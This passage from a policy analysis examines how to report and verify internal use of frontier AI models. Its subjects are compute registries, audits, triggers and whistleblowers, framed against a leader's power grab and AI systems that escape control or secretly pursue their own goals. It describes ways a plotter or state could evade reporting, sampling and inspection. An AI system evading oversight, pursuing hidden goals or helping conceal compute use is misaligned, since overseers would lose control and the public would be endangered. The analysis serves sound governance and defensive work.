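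The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, deals with this better. Signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They must also update their reports if a model's capabilities change materially, and the Code gives new tools and an "increase in inference compute" as examples. It is the only one of these texts that treats a rise in inference as a reason to reassess a model. But the developer judges whether the change is material, and it reports nothing if it decides its earlier safety case still holds.

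Regulators also see little of the evidence. California and New York receive summaries, and neither law gives them a way to check these against test results or records of use. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect European regulators to get mainly a general description of the developer's safety procedures, because the Code requires detailed model reports only when a developer places a model on the market. This expectation is hard to reconcile with their view that most internal models legally count as on the market. If regulators adopted that view, they could presumably demand the detailed reports.

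Employees may be the only other source. SB 53, unlike the RAISE Act, requires large developers to give certain staff an anonymous way to raise concerns and to update them monthly on the investigation. This requirement covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who merely noticed 10,000 chips running an unexplained job might not qualify.

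These laws also focus on models that escape control. The California and New York frameworks must address the risk that a model circumvents its oversight, but that risk does not include a model doing exactly what the chief executive tells it to do.

### Proposals for reporting internal use

Apollo Research's report is unusual in treating a power grab as one of the two main dangers of internal deployment, alongside AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. Stix and colleagues argue that a company whose AI rapidly improved itself could gain power without outsiders noticing, and that this power could disrupt democratic institutions. They looked at how other industries handle dangerous products before they go on sale, especially biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides. Developers in those industries assess risks early, limit who can handle the material and share safety information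 with the authorities.

Stix and colleagues recommend five measures for AI companies. Companies would test a system for hidden goals before using it internally, and would set rules on who may use it and for what. A new board and a team under it would oversee internal deployment. Companies would give selected government agencies a description of each system's capabilities and safeguards before using it, and would draw up emergency plans with governments. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer better security and access to energy in return.

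The rules on access would help most against a power grab, because a leader who wanted 100,000 copies of a helpful-only model would have to break them or get someone to approve an exception. But the measures are voluntary, and that leader could probably choose the board's members. The government would also learn what a system can do, but not what the company is doing with it.

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The idea has support inside the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*).

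In August, ARI described one version of such a duty in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law. The duty would apply to developers that had trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential reports every quarter and would have four business days to report any material change in how far AI had automated their research.

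The reports would rely on figures that an outsider could audit, such as the share of compute doing autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person had examined. Developers would also have to show that people have enough time and information to check an AI system's output, and can intervene before anyone builds on it. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for mistakes they corrected in good faith. In an emergency, senior officials could halt internal use for 72 hours, or longer if they asked a court to extend the order.

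ARI's blueprint would give the government far more information than SB 53 does, but its regular disclosures concern AI research and development. They would probably not cover mathematics, such as OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, or agents planning a political campaign or breaking into a ministry. Developers would have to address risks including hacking, manipulation and loss of control, but not misuse by their own leaders.

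In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job, including the chips it used, when it ran and who or what started it. For internal inference, the log would also include the model, the number of tokens and any research jobs that the model launched. Each company would publish a breakdown of its compute use every two weeks. In their example, 64% of compute goes to research that makes AI more capable, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle.

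Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of projects, perhaps 30, chosen in proportion to their compute. If the sample covered all of a company's work, a project using 1% of the compute would have this chance of appearing in any one disclosure:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

The chance would rise to about 84% over six disclosures, or 12 weeks. But Dean and Larsen designed the plan to verify a slowdown in AI progress, so they would sample only projects outside capabilities research, to catch companies that disguise such research as something else. A plotter could avoid the sample by filing a secret project under capabilities research, unless the sample were extended to all internal work.

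Dean and Larsen accept that executives might lie and that staff might conspire without the leadership's knowledge. They still expect the reporting duty to make boards check their own companies more carefully, because directors would want to be sure they weren't signing false statements. Kwon and Casper suggest making executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent how they use internal systems. That might worry the lawyers and managers who help prepare a report more than it would worry a leader who expects to be above the law soon.

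### What should trigger a report

A law cannot require owners to report every internal job, so it needs a trigger that identifies the important ones. The table compares five possible triggers by how they would apply to routine commercial use, how well they would work if an owner wanted secrecy, and what they would cost.

| Trigger | Routine commercial use | Secrecy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the fleet | Picks up any large project, whatever it is for | Owner can split a project or merge it with others | Low |
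| Number of copies | Picks up coding agents and customer services | Harder to hide if the logs are complete | Low to moderate |
| Purpose | Few reports if the list is narrow | Owner can give a false purpose | High, because someone must classify the work |
| Capability of the model | Picks up every use of the strongest models | Developer can delay or skip the test | High for testing, low afterwards |
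| Who gave the order | Very few reports | Leader can act through someone else | Low if approvals are already on record |

Developers can already calculate how they divide their compute between uses. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work took about 12% of its research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic favours such figures partly because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). But the same percentage lets larger owners run more copies. One per cent of a million H100s could run 100,000 copies in the earlier example, while 1% of the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned at the end of 2025 could run about 500,000.

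Counting copies would treat all owners alike and better reflect the danger, which is the size of the workforce that one person can command. A threshold of 10,000 copies would have covered OpenAI's run. But a copy is hard to define, since one set of chips can serve many conversations at once, and a copy that writes 500 tokens per second does ten times the work of one that writes 50. Tokens per day would be a more reliable measure. The 100,000 copies would produce about 430 billion tokens a day.

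A law could exempt inference for outside customers so that most commercial work wouldn't have to be reported. A plotter might then pose as a customer by renting the model through a friendly company, but that would at least create a transaction with an account and an identity to check. The law would also have to count all jobs for the same project together. Otherwise, an owner could stay below the reporting threshold by splitting the work among ten teams of 9,000 copies each.

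Lawmakers could instead list the purposes that matter, which Forethought's concerns suggest would include hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy. But even a careful list would cover a lot of innocent work, since companies try to break their own security to test it, and advertising is persuasion. Dean and Larsen found it hard to define capabilities research precisely, and "political strategy" is no easier. According to Kwon and Casper, rules based on what a system does fit the danger well but depend on what companies say, while rules based on compute are easier to check but may cover the wrong uses.

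A capability trigger would require reporting once a model passed a test. Anthropic has such a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model meets it when overall progress is at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded from public evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already met it. If a well-informed outsider and the developer can disagree, a regulator would have trouble proving that a report was late. The trigger would also make everything the company later did with the model reportable, including routine uses such as summarising meetings.

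None of the proposals bases reporting on who ordered the job, although that trigger fits the argument about coups best. A law could require a report whenever a senior executive personally ordered a large internal job, or whenever one person could direct thousands of copies of a model without a colleague's approval. Few chief executives start computing jobs themselves, so routine work would produce hardly any reports. But a plotter would give the order through an assistant or an AI agent. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record which agent started each job, so an investigator could trace the order back to a person.

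Trade secrets complicate reporting on internal use. With Anthropic's cooperation, the research organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions. Public reports on internal use would probably contain just as little evidence, even from honest companies. Confidential reports could contain much more, but the public would then have to trust the officials who read them.

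The triggers would work better together than alone. A law could use a capability test to decide which models it covered and a token count to identify large internal jobs. The owner would have to state the purpose of a job and name the person who approved it only for those large jobs. Most owners would then have little to report beyond a total.

OpenAI's 88 hours are less than the four business days that ARI would allow for an urgent filing, so a project of that length could still be over before the government heard of it. Requiring advance notice of very large jobs would solve this, but researchers often start and stop experiments at short notice and would resent the delay. A fair compromise might be to require notice only when a job would use an unreleased model and exceed a high token threshold.

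Most of these rules and proposals also don't cover a ministry or company that runs someone else's model. A law could cover them by requiring whoever controls the chips to report, but this might achieve little with governments. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that was running the models itself.

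## Checking what owners report

An owner can mislead a regulator by leaving chips out of a report or by lying about what the declared chips are doing. Each lie needs a different check, because a complete list of chips would not show which ones were running a secret project, and an accurate log of every job on the declared chips would be little use if the owner had another data centre the regulator didn't know about.

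Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use this division in a scheme for checking agreements between states. They observe that a cheat will pick whichever lie is harder to detect, so a system of checks is roughly as good as its weakest part. Their scheme covers uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, including frontier training and running models for millions of customers, but not a short project on a small part of a fleet.

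### Finding undeclared chips

A regulator could start with a registry that lists every advanced chip, its owner and its location. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that make such chips, so the regulator could record most new chips at the factory. Each later owner would then register any sale or move.

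The registry lets a regulator compare two parties' records. Suppose a manufacturer reports delivering 100,000 chips to a company that declares only 90,000. The company would have to present the other 10,000 or show that it had sold, returned or scrapped them. There is no sale of finished chips to record for Google's TPUs, so the registry would have to start with shipments from the factory and from Broadcom.

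*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide registry with a documented chain of custody for each chip. The writers, one of whom works for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, want the registry to help enforce a ban on very large training runs, but it would be useful even without a ban. They compare this kind of checking to a tax audit, which looks for what earlier controls missed. A tax office also compares what people declare with what their employers report, much as a chip regulator would compare owners' reports with those of suppliers.

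Millions of chips are already in use, and no government has a central record of them. Scher and Thiergart would look for them through owners' reports, intelligence work and whistleblowers. The problem should shrink quickly if the world's computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, because chips sold before the registry opened would make up about 30% of capacity after one year and 9% after two.

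Inspectors can check the registry by visiting a data centre and looking for a random sample of the listed chips. If the owner had secretly removed 1% of them, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip with a probability of:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of chips inspectors need to sample barely increases with the size of the fleet. Cameras and monitored exits could show whether anyone removed chips between visits, as similar measures did under nuclear arms treaties.

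A chip could also help prove its location. A server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond must come from less than 150 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which grades 20 methods by how ready they are, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart still expect this method to take two to four years, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else.

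### Evidence from buildings, power and suppliers

A registry can't track chips that were never entered in it, so inspectors also need ways to find hidden sites. Data centres also need specialised cooling and electrical equipment, and the suppliers' documents may show deliveries to an undeclared site. Customs records can reveal unusual trade routes. Financial audits can show whether a company spent more on equipment than its declared fleet would have cost.

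Power use is a rougher check on what owners report. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to electricity, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 11 megawatts, but a factory could use as much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers power monitoring good enough today to spot large users of electricity, but it cannot distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The paper found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

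Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, and infrared images can show the heat from a running one, but neither shows what kind of chips are inside. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings, though a search might work if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement for a similar reason. But they point out that hiding a building usually takes more money and more contractors, so there are more potential witnesses.

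### Confirming what declared chips are doing

The owner's logs are the first evidence of how it used the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cloud companies' billing records, and their power to cut off a customer, as ready to use now, but neither covers developers that own their compute. If a law required those developers to keep equivalent logs, someone else would have to verify the logs.

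An outside inspector could check an owner's report by classifying the workload from its patterns of power use and network traffic. Scher and Thiergart think a determined state could disguise such patterns fairly cheaply. They suggest first giving the inspector temporary access to the code. The inspector would watch the owner run an approved job and record its pattern, and would afterwards need only the measurements. If the pattern changed, the inspector would ask to see the code again. They expect this to take less than two years to set up. But developers often change their models, so the inspector might need to see the code very frequently.

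It may be easier to rule out a large training run than to identify every job. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a fleet into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Chips in different groups could not exchange data quickly enough to train a large model together, but each group could still run a trained language model. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code, and the method needs less than a year of preparation. Advances in training over slow connections could weaken the method, and it would do nothing about a secret workforce of AI agents.

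Re-running samples of declared work gives much more detail. During training, the owner would save copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with the data and code. An inspector would choose some intervals at random, repeat the computation on separate machines, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. An owner who invented the records would need them to pass this test at any interval the inspector might choose.

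Baker and colleagues argue that the method can work for inference too. They list six reasons a model may give different answers to the same input, including deliberate randomness and rounding errors, and describe a remedy for each. Storing the inputs and outputs would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model. The harder requirement is a computing cluster that both sides trust to run the test without leaking the owner's secrets. Re-running can also confirm that a certain model produced a certain plan, but it cannot show whether the person who asked for the plan had the right to do so.

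### Measuring the hardware

Logs and samples are more convincing if an inspector has independent measurements of how hard the chips worked. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use and power. But Nvidia designed these counters to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's internal software may be able to interfere with them.

One proposed replacement would put about 10,000 tiny security circuits on each chip to deduct computations from an authorised allowance. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would use up to about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expresses doubt that circuits so small could resist skilled physical attacks. Another design places a separate processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Neither design has a working prototype.

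Security features on existing chips have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses that researchers found in its own and AMD's versions during 2024. Fixing a flaw in the hardware itself might require replacing the chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because owners can attach them to chips they already have. A network tap records a sample of the data passing between chips so that an inspector can compare it with the declared job. The tap works only if the traffic is unencrypted or the owner shares the key, and the most thorough versions would need new hardware next to the chips. Power sensors are simpler, but inspectors might need one for every chip to get precise results. They could instead put one on each rack and accept larger errors.

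Even with a perfect power reading, an inspector cannot directly calculate how many operations the chips performed, because chips can work at anything from less than 1% to about 90% of their peak speed, depending on the job and the software. The inspector therefore needs a method that allows for this uncertainty.

### An audit in outline

Suppose a company declares 100,000 H100s, and inspectors have confirmed the number. Over a 90-day quarter, the most that the fleet could do is:

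100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations

The company declares a training run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations and customer inference of 3.6 × 10²⁵. Together these are only 28% of the maximum, but no real fleet gets close to its peak, so the other 72% is not evidence of anything. One of Baker and colleagues' methods is to calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed share of peak)

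An H100's peak is about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour. The auditor assumes that the company works efficiently, because otherwise a company with very good software could finish the declared work early and use the spare time in secret.

| Use of the fleet | Declared operations | Assumed share of peak | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 50% | 100 |
| Customer inference | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 20% | 50 |
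| Idle or under repair, confirmed by power meters | None | None | 26 |
| Total explained | | | 176 |
| Total available | | | 216 |
| Unexplained | | | 40 |

The unexplained 40 million chip-hours equal about 18,500 chips running all quarter. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could perform 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a training run well above the European threshold. Under the earlier assumptions about inference, they could instead run about 185,000 copies of a model.

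The gap may have an innocent explanation. If training had really achieved 40% of peak and inference 16%, the same declared work would have taken 187.5 million chip-hours instead of 150 million, leaving only 2.5 million over. The auditor could test this by re-running and timing part of the work, and by comparing the company's efficiency with that of similar fleets. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for a declared 10²⁵. The auditor has to allow for such repetition without accepting it as an excuse for a gap of any size.

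Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear results in stages. The inspector would first ask for an explanation, then examine the suspicious machines or jobs more closely, and then ask to see more of the company's code. In an extreme case, the inspector could demand that the company switch off some of its chips during the investigation. A shutdown could be very expensive for an honest company, so the inspector would need strong evidence.

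This kind of audit would probably catch a large secret training run but miss smaller projects. By the earlier estimate, a run like OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem might need 1,000 H100s for 88 hours. That is 88,000 chip-hours, or 0.04% of this fleet's quarterly capacity, which is too little to distinguish from the audit's margin of error. Detailed job logs might show the run if they were complete. Otherwise, the regulator would have to learn about it from a person.

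### Employees as a source of evidence

Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Technicians, suppliers and finance staff may also notice something wrong.

Employees may not realise that their employer has lied, because they never see what it told the regulator. Baker and colleagues propose that the company regularly send relevant staff to an office the inspectors control, where each person could privately read the declarations about their own work and say whether they were true. Every visit would last the same time, so the employer could not tell who had raised a concern. The visits would also protect staff whose computers and phones the employer might be watching.

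Paying whistleblowers could also help. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to people who reported financial wrongdoing. It pays them 10–30% of the resulting fines. Rewards may encourage false accusations, but a regulator can withhold payment until it has independent confirmation.

Inspectors could also interview staff who have not come forward and look for contradictions between their accounts. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

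All of this works less well if a leader needs only a few loyal people, either because AI systems have replaced the rest or because running an existing model takes far fewer staff than training a new one. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI systems to report violations. A chief executive who controlled the training could remove that behaviour, but would need someone's help. The people who install and repair the chips would probably remain, but they rarely know what a computing job is for.

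### What is usable now

Baker and colleagues group the most promising methods into six layers: security features on chips, network taps, power and similar sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. Each layer could in principle detect both undeclared chips and false reports about declared ones, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several layers at once. The scheme is based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. Baker and colleagues consider only the three layers that depend on people to be close to ready.

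The table compares their judgement with the other two assessments.

| Method | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Possible, but hard for existing chips | Less than 1 year | Near-term |
| Data-centre inspections | Useful supplement | Less than 1 year | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little preparation needed | Less than 1 year | Not graded |
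| Re-running declared work | Needs research | 1–5 years | Needs research |
| Secure processor beside the chip | Needs research | 2–5 years | Needs research |

These estimates are rough. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want the checks as urgently as the United States wanted security after the attacks of September 2001. The grades in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* come from one researcher's reading of published work, so they may miss progress inside chip companies and intelligence agencies.

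Measurement built into chips would take longest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature. If chip companies had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, the feature would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. The paper predicts that the few countries that now dominate chip manufacturing will start to lose that position between about 2032 and 2036, and with it their power to insist on such features. Adding a processor beside existing chips could be quicker. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a simple version that reports a chip's location would take one to two years to develop and about a year to make and install.

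Research on these added processors has received little funding. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024, about what Anthropic's lease with SpaceX costs every two and a half hours.

### Companies under law and states that can refuse

A government can check a domestic company without waiting for this technology. It can use inspection powers like those in the Defense Production Act, and order chip makers and power companies to hand over their own figures. Refusing would itself break the law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that companies would mainly attack a chip's software. Some existing chips have defences against that. American regulators mostly lack a law requiring regular checks.

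A state has many more ways to resist. It can keep inspectors out, threaten witnesses and order its own chip companies to cooperate in a deception. It can also take a security chip apart in its laboratories. Doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be impractical, so the bigger danger is a hidden weakness that the state has its manufacturers build into all of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends hardware that shows signs of tampering, since no design is likely to keep out every state, but inspectors would still need access to look for those signs.

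If a state refuses checks, other governments can still use exporters' records, satellite images, intelligence and accounts from people who leave the country. Scher and Thiergart suggest guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers. Exporters' records would be of little use for checking a state that makes its own chips. Scher and Thiergart also point out that two important uses of AI, research on AI itself and hacking, may have few visible effects.

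States can agree in advance to treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That gives inspectors some leverage over a country that has joined the agreement. But the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an inspection body of this kind, still needs governments' consent to enter their nuclear sites and cannot shut those sites down.

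Where governments build AI data centres can make future inspections easier or harder. Scher and Thiergart advise keeping them away from sensitive military sites, where a state has good reasons to turn foreigners away. The US Army's plan to lease land on nine bases for data centres goes against this advice.

### Secrecy, security and surveillance

Developers would object that inspectors could steal their models. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose running the checks on machines that both sides guard and releasing only a small amount of information, ideally just whether the owner passed. They also suggest using AI auditors that could investigate freely and then have their memory wiped. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using protected areas on chips. The test is encouraging, but it involved willing partners and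 does not show that the chips could withstand a hostile government.

Monitoring devices could be used for spying or sabotage. To reduce that risk, both sides could agree on a simple design, keep the devices off the internet, and open a random sample to check that nothing has been added. A registry also shows where the chips are, which would help anyone who wanted to attack or seize them. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That addresses the worry about a foreign attack, but not about a president who wants to seize the chips.

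Checking inference raises the most serious privacy problem, because the records include what people typed. Baker and colleagues would exempt small users, store only a sample, delete it within days if nothing looked wrong, or let large customers keep their own records. Each of these protections also makes cheating easier to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* accepts that no design can offer both perfect privacy and perfect verification.

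Some of the proposed hardware could also switch chips off, which would give whoever controlled it enormous power over other countries' economies. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce that danger. It would be simpler to install devices that can only measure, and have a court or treaty body issue any order to stop.
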